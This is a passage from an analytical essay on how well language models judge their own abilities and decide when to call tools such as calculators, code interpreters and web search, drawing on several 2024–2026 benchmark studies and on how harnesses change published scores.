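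A model would find it hard to predict either kind of error from how a problem looks. GPT-5 receives long numbers in groups of three digits, with a shorter group at the end if the length is not a multiple of three. It was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, so it could be more likely to get a 60-digit sum right than a 59-digit one. Close carries occur in about a fifth of columns, and for several models the errors on them seemed to be independent of each other. Such small risks add up, as they do in long multiplication. With 20 close carries, typical of a 100-digit sum, a model that gets 1% of them wrong has an 82% chance of getting them all right, and one that gets 5% wrong has a 36% chance.

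With code execution, Gemini usually wrote a short Python script. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or copying the result wrongly. Bie and colleagues gave only Gemini a tool, so their experiment does not show whether GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 would have used one as dependably. All these models now have successors, some of which multiply nine-digit numbers correctly in small informal tests.

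### Writing the right request

Adding two numbers needs only a very simple program. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of basic tasks, such as sorting a list, multiplying several numbers and finding a median. They gave twelve models a calculator, an interactive Python session and a program for running code. The last column of the table shows the gain from tools divided by the model's failure rate without them.

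| Model | Without tools | With tools | Net share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.2% | 71% |
| o3 | 97.3% | 99.2% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.1% | 98.9% | 71% |
| GPT-5-nano | 96.1% | 97.5% | 35% |
| o3-mini | 94.2% | 98.3% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.3% | 97.1% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.2% | 96.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.4% | 97.9% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | 93.5% | 58% |
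| Phi-4 | 78.9% | 83.1% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.8% | 89.7% | 59% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2% | 74.6% | 8% |

Every model improved with tools, but the gain in percentage points is a poor measure of how well a model uses them. GPT-5 gained only 1.9 points because it had few failures to begin with, and tools eliminated most of those. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, gained 4.2 points, but its failures fell by only a fifth. A few lines of Python would solve any of these tasks. Phi-4 was more accurate than Llama 3.3 70B without tools but more than six points less accurate with them. Skill at using a tool is therefore partly separate from skill at the task, and a model needs to judge both to predict how well it will do with tools.

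The small gains are less certain than the large ones. Without tools, GPT-4.1 scored 92.2% in this comparison but 89.9% in the study's main results, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.3% and 90.2%. The score without tools can evidently differ by two or three points between runs, which is more than GPT-5 or o3 gained. The totals also don't show whether a tool made some correct answers wrong. A gain of four points could mean that the tool fixed four answers in a hundred, or that it fixed ten and spoiled six that the model would have got right by itself.

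Srivastava and colleagues inspected the failed attempts and found three main causes. Some requests were malformed, such as `45 * 67 * 89 *`, which ends with an operator. Sometimes the model chose the wrong tool, as when it sent `hanoi(5)`, a request to solve a puzzle with five discs, to the calculator, which can't run a program. In other cases the code ran but its logic was wrong. For instance, it sorted a list in descending order when the task required ascending order. Malformed requests and wrong tools were the main problems for models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. On a harder set of tasks, the leading models failed mostly because of wrong logic.

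The harder set included the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time. It also included placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Tools raised accuracy by 20 to 35 points on the standard sizes. Even with tools, accuracy fell by 23 to 37 points when the puzzles grew from five discs to seven, or from eight queens to twelve on a larger board.

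Two things could explain this drop, though the study does not test them separately. First, a program that is fast enough for a small problem may be too slow for a larger one. There are 40,320 ways to place eight queens with one in each row and column, so a program can try them all, but for twelve queens there are about 479 million, and the same program may run out of time. Second, a correct program for five discs also works for seven, but the model may have to copy out every move, and the shortest solution grows from 31 moves to 127. In either case, a model with a code interpreter should not assume that the size of a problem no longer matters.

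The models' replies also used roughly 1.3 to 2.4 times as many tokens with tools as without. Phi-4-reasoning used more than 8,000 tokens per problem and gained 2.3 points.

### Noticing a wrong result

When a request has the wrong logic, the model gets back a precise-looking but wrong number. It can still avoid the error if it notices that the number can't be right. In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested whether five models notice wrong results by showing them altered calculator outputs. They generated 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), with numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. For each result, they changed a digit, added or removed digits, or reversed the sign, so 25 could become 21, 205 or −25.

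The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. In the worst case, accuracy was 47% lower than without a calculator. The researchers then warned the models that the tool sometimes gives incorrect answers and told them to verify its output. In a separate test, the models only had to accept or reject a result. Half the results were right and half were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the models' scores when they wrote out their reasoning.

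| Model | Correct answers, no warning | Correct answers, with warning | Correct verdicts, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% | 96% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% | 59% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% | 95% |

GPT-3.5 could solve most of these problems but failed when the calculator gave a wrong answer. A one-sentence warning recovered much of the lost accuracy, so many of the errors came from relying on the calculator. In the accept-or-reject test, however, a warning tended to make the smaller models reject correct results, and GPT-3.5's share of correct verdicts fell from 70% to 67%. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were much better at both tasks, and the warning changed their results little.

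The models were more likely to reject a result when more of its characters were wrong, and the numerical size of the error mattered less. All five rejected far fewer wrong results when the correct answer was above a million, when a calculator is most useful and mental checks are hardest. They also found errors more easily in problems they could solve unaided, although the larger models noticed most errors even in problems they could not solve.

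All five models are obsolete, and the larger ones already did much better than the smaller ones in 2024, so we can't infer from these percentages how well current models would do. Calculators also rarely break, but Sun and colleagues used one as a simple stand-in for tools that make mistakes without warning, such as search engines, image recognition and other language models. A model using such tools may need to know when to distrust them as much as when to call them.

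### Scores that developers publish

Developers of the leading models report scores with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. The scores for Claude Mythos Preview come from a web page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, which is based on Anthropic's own evaluation. The scores for Claude Mythos 5 come from a forum post about Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for the model. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* gives DeepSeek's own scores for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, as published in October 2026.

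| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |

A score on this many questions has a margin of error of about two points, so the gains are real improvements on the test, but they do not measure how much a calculator alone helps. Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages, run code and call tools from inside its own programs. The harness also summarised long conversations so that the model could keep working for up to three million tokens. DeepSeek's documentation does not describe the tools its model had.

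A model with web access could also look up the answers, because people discuss the questions online. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss them, had Claude Opus 4.6 check the records of each attempt, and counted an answer as wrong if the tested model had found it on such a site. Without precautions like these, looked-up answers could account for part of the gain.

DeepSeek's model comes last in both columns, but tools bring it much closer to the other two. It trails Mythos 5 by 16.3 points without tools and by 4.5 with them. The two Claude models are about equal with tools, although Mythos 5 scores slightly higher without them.

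A score is easy to misread if its setup is missing. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes a score of 57.2% with tools from OpenAI's launch table for that model. Mythos Preview scored nearly the same, 56.8%, without tools. Zoom, the video-call company, keeps a separate ranking for systems with tools. Its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* attributes this partly to the official leaderboard's focus on models without them.

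### Memory and the rest of the harness

The harness can change a score greatly without adding a calculator or a search engine. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons. The table gives the scores from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

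| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what information they retain for the model. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work. OpenAI designed both features for its models, and neither performs calculations.

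OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

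OpenAI has an interest in showing that the harness caused a low score. The September results are stronger evidence because ARC Prize ran the tests itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. This result also complicates OpenAI's account, because with reasoning set to none there should be little hidden reasoning to keep. A better record of the game may therefore explain much of the gain.

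The Next Web also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness, as many news reports did, including its own. The two scores come from different harnesses as well as different models. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

ARC Prize separately tested Astra in another harness, where it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people it tested had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%, with the Strands harness. This is weaker evidence than ARC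 Prize's tests because the claim comes from the harness's own makers.

### Forecasts and the tools they assume

Whether a model is right to say "I can do this" depends on which tools it has. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly forecast that it would average 89% on the basic maths tasks without tools. If the researchers had then tested it with tools, it would have scored 98% and looked underconfident by almost nine points. If it had forecast 98%, expecting to have tools, it would have looked equally overconfident in a test without them. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same mismatch would make DeepSeek's model appear to be wrong by 17 points, even if it knew its abilities exactly. A mismatch could also explain some of Claude Opus 4.5's very low forecasts on long multiplication, if the chat product ran hidden code during the attempts.

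A study therefore has to say which tools the model had when it made its forecast and when it attempted the problem, and whether the forecast prompt mentioned them. It should also say how many calls the model could make and what the harness did with earlier reasoning, since a model cannot tell from a question alone whether the harness will delete its plans. Researchers should also count the calls the model made, because a model may not use a tool it has, as Gemini's missed calls in the addition test show.

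Researchers would learn even more by asking for two forecasts, one for each setup. A model that forecasts 90% without a calculator and 98% with one has predicted both its own skill and how much the tool will help on average, and a paired test can check both numbers. Asking for both forecasts on every task would also show whether the model expects the tool to help on the tasks it would otherwise fail.

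## Choosing whether to call a tool

When a model is free to use or ignore a tool, its choice implies a judgement about whether it can do the task alone or would do better with the tool. Researchers can check this judgement by comparing the model's results with and without the tool, so they don't have to rely on stated probabilities.

### How to score a choice

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested seven models on six tasks under three conditions: the model had no tool, had to use the tool, or saw a description of the tool and chose whether to use it. They released the study in May 2026 and revised it that August.

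Models could search the web in three of the tasks and use a calculator in the other three. Each search returned the title, snippet and web address of up to five Google results. GPT-5.5 was the only closed commercial model tested. The six open models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B.

Let s₀ be a model's score on a task without the tool and s₁ its score when it has to use the tool, both from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues define four quantities.

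| Quantity | Measurement |
|---|---|
| True need | Whether s₀ is too low, meaning a wrong answer or, on open-ended questions, a score below 0.9 |
| True utility | s₁ − s₀, which is negative if the tool makes the answer worse |
| Perceived need | The model's reply when asked, with no tool on offer, whether it needs help or knows the answer |
| Perceived utility | Whether the model calls the tool when it is free to choose |

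The need for a tool depends only on the model and the task. The tool's utility also depends on what it returns and how well the model uses it, so a model that knew its own limits perfectly could still choose badly. Need and utility are linked because a tool can add at most 1 − s₀ to the score, where s₀ is the model's score without the tool.

The need for a tool also has to be measured separately for each model, because a question that one model needs a search engine to answer may be easy for another. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) criticises earlier studies in which people or another model labelled each question as needing a tool or not.

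Perceived utility is the weakest of the four measures. Wu and colleagues infer that a model expects a tool to help when it calls one, but training that rewarded calls could also lead a model to call a tool without expecting it to help. Perceived need is hard to measure reliably because small changes in the wording of the question noticeably changed the models' replies.

### Searching for facts

In the main task, each model wrote a paragraph in reply to "could you tell me what you know about" followed by one of 500 names from real ChatGPT conversations. Some names were obscure, such as CDA01, part of the product code for a device that measures electric current. GPT-4o split each answer into claims and checked them on the web, and the score is the share of claims it accepted. The table gives average scores, with the percentage of names searched in brackets. The last column averages the higher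 of the first two scores for each name.

| Model | No search | Forced search | Free choice | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32) | 0.94 (39) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30) | 0.81 (61) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56) | 0.88 (51) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95) | 0.87 (60) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92) | 0.85 (59) |
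| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0) | 0.88 (51) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100) | 0.83 (57) |

A model that chooses well when to search should score higher than one that searches equally often but picks the names at random. For GPT-OSS, random searches on 30% of the names should give a score of about 0.61 + 0.30 × 0.15, or 0.655. Its own choices gave 0.72, so it got nearly three-quarters of the benefit of searching every name. Qwen3-30B-A3B also did better than random, with 0.80 against 0.76. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85, the same as random searches would have given, but search added so little to its average that even good choices might not show up clearly.

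When Wu and colleagues repeated GPT-OSS's test with the search engine Perplexity, 79 of the model's searches were useful and 65 were not. The model still skipped 94 searches that would have been useful.

Search can make answers better or worse. Forced search moved 154 of the 350 GPT-OSS answers that scored below 0.9 without search into a higher band (the bands were 0–0.1, 0.1–0.9 and 0.9–1). Of the 150 answers already in the top band, 48 dropped out of it. For example, when asked about "Sky Blue" without search, GPT-OSS described the colour and scored 1. With search, it described Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and scored 0.58. Search changed the model's interpretation of an ambiguous question, which would be hard to predict even with complete knowledge of colours.

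Mistral never searched, although forced search raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. It might have overrated its knowledge or underrated the search engine. It might also have taken the question literally, since the question was about what it knew. On a set of direct factual questions, such as "Who is the richest billionaire in China?", Mistral searched 80% of the time and scored as well as it did with forced search. The figure of zero is slightly uncertain because another table in the paper lists 172 searches for Mistral on the task with names. However, its score there is the same as its score without search, as expected if it made none.

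### Why the best score in hindsight is out of reach

The last column of the table shows the score a model would get by choosing with hindsight, after seeing both answers. GPT-5.5 scored nine points lower, but bad choices may not explain the whole gap. A model has to choose before it sees either answer, so if the answers vary by chance, even perfect self-knowledge would not let it reach the hindsight score.

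Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, with or without search. Its chance is still 50% however it decides whether to search. If researchers run it once in each condition and count the better result, it succeeds 75% of the time, because it fails only when both runs fail. The extra 25 percentage points come from having two attempts and knowing which one worked.

In symbols, with N questions, the hindsight score is

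(1/N) × Σ max(s₀, s₁),

where s₀ and s₁ are the scores from single runs. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), a study of how to choose among models, defines the true optimum with expected scores instead. For a choice about a tool, it would be

(1/N) × Σ max(μ₀, μ₁),

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the average scores over many runs of the same question. This is the most that a chooser could expect even if it knew both averages exactly. When single runs vary, the hindsight score is typically higher.

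The difference matters most for GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues ran the open models at temperature 0, which largely removes randomness from the choice of words. GPT-5.5 does not offer that setting, so they ran it at temperature 1. If a model had an 85% chance of answering each question correctly, with or without search, its hindsight score would be 1 − 0.15², or about 0.98. Chance would add less to the scores for names, because they are shares of correct claims, which vary less than right or wrong answers. It could still account for much of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94. Even at temperature 0, changes in the search results or in GPT-4o's marking can inflate the hindsight score.

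Studies of related choices show how large the effect can be. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) makes the general point about systems that choose which model answers a question. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), always picking the model estimated most likely to solve each problem would have given 97.4%, while the hindsight score from one answer per model ranged from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which answers the researchers kept. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studies how many answers to sample for each science problem. Choosing the number using half of the samples and scoring that choice on the other half lowered the hindsight score by 2.2 points for a Qwen model and 2.6 for a Llama model. Wu and colleagues could correct their figures in the same way if they ran each condition several times.

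For now, it is safer to compare a model's choices with the better of two simple rules, always searching and never searching. On the names, GPT-5.5 came within 0.01 of the better rule and GPT-OSS within 0.04, while Mistral fell short by 0.13.

A model that chooses when to search can also beat both rules. On 500 questions from real users, GPT-OSS scored 0.53 without search, 0.45 with forced search and 0.57 when it chose for itself. GPT-5.5 narrowly beat both rules on the 314 direct factual questions, scoring 0.65 without search, 0.57 with forced search and 0.66 when it chose. Those answers were marked either right or wrong, so its hindsight score of 0.76 implies that forced search corrected 11% of the answers and made 19% wrong, though some would have changed anyway because of random sampling. Some models' choices are clearly better than random, but many individual calls fit Wu and colleagues'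 conclusion that models are unreliable judges of when a tool will help.

### Using a calculator

A calculator returns the same correct result every time, so one might expect the choice to be easier. One calculator task, GSM-Hard, has 1,319 school word problems with large numbers in place of the original small ones. In one, a robe takes 2,287,720 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre. The other two tasks are 1,000 products of several numbers with up to four digits each, and 1,000 squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers without the calculator, with forced use and with a free choice, then the percentage of problems on which the model chose to call it.

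| Model | GSM-Hard | Products | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72, 75, 73 (29) | 99, 100, 100 (66) | 81, 100, 100 (100) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66, 64, 65 (31) | 90, 100, 100 (61) | 11, 100, 99 (97) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62, 57, 61 (63) | 42, 100, 100 (97) | 1, 100, 100 (100) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 60, 56, 59 (56) | 78, 100, 100 (100) | 0, 95, 95 (100) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59, 55, 56 (94) | 42, 100, 100 (100) | 1, 100, 100 (100) |
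| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 52, 28, 51 (5) | 31, 29, 29 (11) | 0, 66, 35 (56) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18, 2, 2 (97) | 17, 0, 0 (100) | 0, 0, 0 (100) |

On products and squares, most models called the calculator nearly every time, whether or not they needed it. GPT-5.5 called it for 66% of the products, although it got 99% of them right without it. Such calls are unnecessary by Wu and colleagues' definition, but when the calculator is free and always right, they do little harm, and calling it for every product would be a sensible rule.

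On GSM-Hard, forcing models to use the calculator lowered accuracy for all of them except GPT-5.5. These problems require a model to work out what to calculate and what the result means, and a calculator helps with neither. Even the hindsight score for GPT-5.5 was only 76%, so arithmetic caused few of its failures.

GPT-5.5 rarely reported needing help on GSM-Hard but called the calculator on 29% of the problems. Wu and colleagues treat this as evidence that saying it needs help and calling a tool are separate, but the two can be consistent. A model that estimates it will be right 95% of the time alone and 99% of the time with a calculator can reasonably answer that it doesn't need help and still use the calculator. The answer to a yes-or-no question about need doesn't show whether the model called the calculator for this reason or out of habit.

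Llama 3.2 3B is a clearer case of bad choices. When forced to use the calculator on the GSM-Hard word problems, it gained 10 right answers and lost 219. On the products it gained none and lost 166. When use was optional, it still called the calculator on 97% of the word problems and all of the products. The calculator worked for other models, so Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to how Llama used it or handled its results. To choose well, Llama would have needed to recognise that it was bad at using a calculator.

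Mistral showed a similar weakness on the squares, where it did not favour the problems on which calling the calculator would work. It got none of the 1,000 right unaided, and the calculator produced a right answer for only 656. Mistral called it on 54% of those 656 and on 59% of the other 344.

The researchers also limited every response to 512 tokens. A model might therefore seem to need a calculator when it only needed more space to write out its working. Like the 450-token limit in Kale's experiment, this could make an accurate self-assessment, such as "I don't need help", look wrong. Wu and colleagues note that the limit may also make tools look less useful than they are for models that can reason at length about what a tool returns. The net effect is unknown, and the unaided scores are not the best these models can do.

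### Spending a limited number of calls

When each call costs money, a model also has to decide which tasks justify the expense. Wu and colleagues gave the models a budget of $10,000 for 500 names and varied the price of a search. Most models searched less as the price rose but generally still exceeded the budget, even when the prompt stated how many more searches they could afford. When they had to work out that number themselves, none limited its searches effectively.

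The models also used their searches poorly compared with the best allocation in hindsight. This comparison is harsh for a new reason, because the researchers counted only the searches a model made before its money ran out, whereas the ideal allocation picked the most valuable searches from the whole list. A model that sees one name at a time cannot know whether a harder one is coming. Exceeding a stated limit is better evidence of a failure, because a model can stay within the limit without knowing what comes next.

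Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' internal activations. It often allocated a limited number of tool calls better than the models did, which suggests that the activations contained some useful information about when a tool was needed that the models did not use in their decisions.

### Calling tools on easy problems

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, April 2026) examines whether models use tools on problems they can already solve. The researchers tested models on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school word problems with ordinary numbers. Each model tried every problem eight times without tools, then eight times with the option of running Python. A problem counted as easy for a model if it got the right answer in at least four of the eight attempts without Python, and as hard otherwise.

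Zeng and colleagues report that accuracy on easy problems usually fell when Python was available. GPT-5.2 dropped from 99.3% to 95.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 98.0% to 86.5%. Accuracy on hard problems usually rose, and Gemini 3 Pro improved from 11.9% to 62.9%.

Part of this pattern would appear even if Python made no difference, because the researchers used the same attempts to sort the problems and to measure accuracy without tools. If a model solves a problem half the time, a lucky set of attempts may get the problem classed as easy, and the model will then tend to do worse on the next set. The first two columns below remove this bias by combining the two groups, weighted by size.

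| Model | Without Python | Python available | Calls per easy problem | Calls per hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 83.0% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.3% | 91.8% | 0.98 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.5% | 76.0% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6 | 89.2% | 87.2% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.4% | 69.7% | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Five of the six models did worse overall when they could use Python. The exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, got only 36% of these school-level problems right without Python. The other models got at least 85%, so Claude's low score is more likely due to a fault in how the study ran it or read its answers than to weak arithmetic.

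The other scores may have fallen for reasons other than too many calls. GPT-5.2 made about one call per ten attempts, but its accuracy fell by 3.8 points. If the calls caused the whole drop, more than a third of them would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The instructions describing the tool could also have disrupted the model's work on problems where it made no call. Giving the model the same instructions with the tool switched off would separate these effects.

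The call rates are stronger evidence that the models chose poorly. Gemini, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6 called Python about equally often on easy and hard problems. GPT-5.2 called it twice as often on hard ones, but on no more than a fifth of its attempts. Either these models could not tell which problems they would fail, or they could tell and did not act on it.

The pattern was more extreme on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, though the test used only 60 questions from two years of the competition. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell from 95% to 74% on the 50 questions that were easy for it and rose from 5% to 51% on the other ten. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 52.3% on its 50 easy questions. It solved none of its four hard questions in either condition, and the researchers excluded the remaining six after technical failures. It is hard to attribute a loss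 of nearly half its accuracy to unnecessary calls alone, so the set-up needs checking before anyone treats the result as a fact about GPT-5.2.

#### Two proposed explanations

Zeng and colleagues argue that models call tools too often because they underestimate their own knowledge. To measure ability, they ran models 1,024 times on each problem without tools. The models did not consistently call tools less on problems they solved more often without them. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time, and often made none on problems it almost always failed.

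The model's calls therefore did not track its ability, but the researchers did not ask it how likely it was to succeed. A model that could assess its ability perfectly but called Python out of habit would produce the same results. Zeng and colleagues then trained models to prefer correct solutions with few calls over solutions to the same problem with many. This cut the calls of ReTool-32B, a model trained to use Python, by 83% and raised its accuracy by about three points. But the training directly rewarded fewer calls, so these results don't show that the model had learned anything about its own knowledge.

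The other explanation is reinforcement learning, which does not penalise tool calls if it rewards only right answers. Calls by Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem during such training. The researchers then continued the training but deducted 0.05 per call from the reward of 1 for a right answer. Average calls over three sets of problems fell from 5.1 to 1.7, while accuracy fell by 1.1 points. They also raised the number of attempts compared per problem in each training step from 16 to 32, so the new reward may not account for the whole fall in calls. The result still suggests that training incentives affect how often a model calls a tool, but it comes from small open models, and the developers of GPT-5.2 and Gemini may have used different rewards.

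Concern about excessive tool calls is older than these models. In *SMARTCAL*, Shen, Zhu and Chen (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on questions about obscure people, places and works. On one set of questions, the models misused at least one tool in over 20% of their reasoning steps on average. They also rated their confidence in each choice of tool, and over 90% of these ratings fell in ranges where confidence exceeded the accuracy of the final answers. This comparison overstates how badly the models judged their choices, because a model can choose the right tool and still get the answer wrong. Having GPT-4 Turbo advise the models on which tools to use reduced the problem, and GPT-4's accuracy on the same questions rose from 45% to 64%.

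### Three causes of a bad call

A bad call can result from misjudging oneself, from misjudging the tool, or from a habit of calling whatever is on offer. A rule that Zeng and colleagues derive helps to separate these causes. Let a be the chance of a right answer without the tool, b the chance with it, R the value of a right answer and c the extra cost of a call in the same units. The model should call the tool only if

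R × (b − a) > c.

Suppose a is 0.90, b is 0.92, R is 1 and c is 0.05. The call would gain 0.02 and cost 0.05, so the model should answer unaided. It could make the call anyway for any of three reasons:

- It puts its own chance at 0.60, so the tool seems to add 0.32.
- It puts its chance with the tool at 0.99, so the tool seems to add 0.09.
- It estimates both chances correctly but calls the tool regardless.

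A model may miss a useful call because it overestimates its own ability, underestimates the tool or habitually answers directly. When training doesn't penalise calls, c is effectively zero for the model, so even a gain of 0.02 justifies a call that is wasteful for the user.

Wu and colleagues' measurements can identify some errors of self-judgement, such as when a model reports that it doesn't need a tool and then fails without one. But they cannot show whether a model misjudged a tool or called it out of habit, because they treat the call itself as the model's judgement of the tool. Either explanation could account for Llama's constant calls to a calculator that made its answers worse.

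Tests with irrelevant tools are better at revealing whether models call tools out of habit. Zeng and colleagues gave models requests that none of the available tools could help with. The leading models correctly refrained from calling one 80.2% of the time on average, and the open models 62.5%. Uncertainty about its own knowledge doesn't justify a model's calling a tool in these cases, since the tools could not have helped. Some of the errors could still come from misunderstanding what a tool does.

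Another paper with the main title *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), separate from Wu and colleagues', provides more evidence that models call tools out of habit. The six models it tested were much better at calling a tool when a call was appropriate than at holding back when it was not. In one example, the user had not named a song or a device, but the model called a Spotify tool instead of asking for them. By the researchers' measurements, the models leaned towards calling even when their internal signals for and against a call were equally strong. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) likewise claims that models hold information about whether a tool is needed, but that their calls do not reflect it.

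To separate all three causes, researchers would have to change one thing at a time or ask the model for both probabilities. The table shows what each cause predicts.

| Test | Misjudging oneself | Misjudging the tool | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for forecasts with and without the tool, then check both | The forecast without the tool is wrong | The forecast with the tool is wrong | Both are right, but the calls don't follow them |
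| Tell the model its measured success rate without the tool | Choices improve | Little change | Little change |
| Tell the model its measured success rate with the tool | Little change | Choices improve | Little change |
| Offer a tool that clearly cannot help | Calls stop | Calls may continue | Calls continue |

Several causes can operate at once, so a model's choices may improve only after it has learned both success rates. These rates should be for small groups of similar problems, because an average for a whole test would not show which problems need a call. Wu and colleagues' products would suit such an experiment, but each call would need to carry a penalty, because otherwise a model that always uses the calculator is making no mistake.

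## Declining or handing over a task when errors are costly

An unnecessary call to a calculator does little harm. Other mistakes have serious consequences, and a model that is likely to make one may do better to decline the task or hand it to someone else. The right choice depends on how likely the model is to succeed, how much good a success would do and how much harm a failure would do.

### When to accept a task

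Suppose a success earns 1, a failure costs L, and declining earns nothing. A model with probability p of succeeding can expect to earn p − (1 − p) × L if it accepts. This is above zero when

p > L / (1 + L).

If a failure loses as much as a success gains, L is 1 and the model should accept the task whenever its chance of success exceeds one half. Kalai and colleagues propose a marking scheme that uses the same rule to calculate the penalty from a chosen threshold.

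Now suppose a model estimates its chance of success at 0.8 when it is really 0.4. By that estimate, accepting earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per task, so the model accepts. It actually loses 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per task on average. Over 100 such tasks, that is a loss of 20 instead of the estimated gain of 60. Accepting is the right choice given an estimate of 0.8, so the loss comes entirely from the error in the estimate.

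| Cost of a failure | Accept above | Right decision at 0.4 | Decision of a model that believes 0.8 | Average result per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | Accept | Accept | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | Decline | Accept | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Decline | Accept | −1.40 |
| 9 | 0.90 | Decline | Decline | 0 |

The model chooses wrongly only when the threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.8, which means the loss from a failure is between two-thirds and four times the gain from a success. How much harm the same overconfidence does therefore depends on the size of the loss relative to the gain.

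### A model working as a contractor

Barkan and colleagues tested such decisions in the second experiment of their December 2025 study. Each model played a software contractor and received nine successive offers to write a Python function from BigCodeBench. It earned $1 for a correct function and lost $1 for an incorrect one. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the function and learned whether the function passed the tests. The model could still see all earlier offers, decisions and results.

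The researchers built the sequences from 271 problems that all the models in the original experiment had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Each sequence had nine problems, so there were 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable problems, and the researchers used each pattern once. Half of the problems at every position were therefore solvable, and earlier results gave no clue about whether the next problem would be. The researchers adjusted the problems slightly for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, and switched reasoning off for the reasoning models, as in the forecasts on single problems.

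The instructions strongly encouraged the models to be cautious. They described some contracts as very challenging, told the models to decline any they were not confident about, and said that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence.

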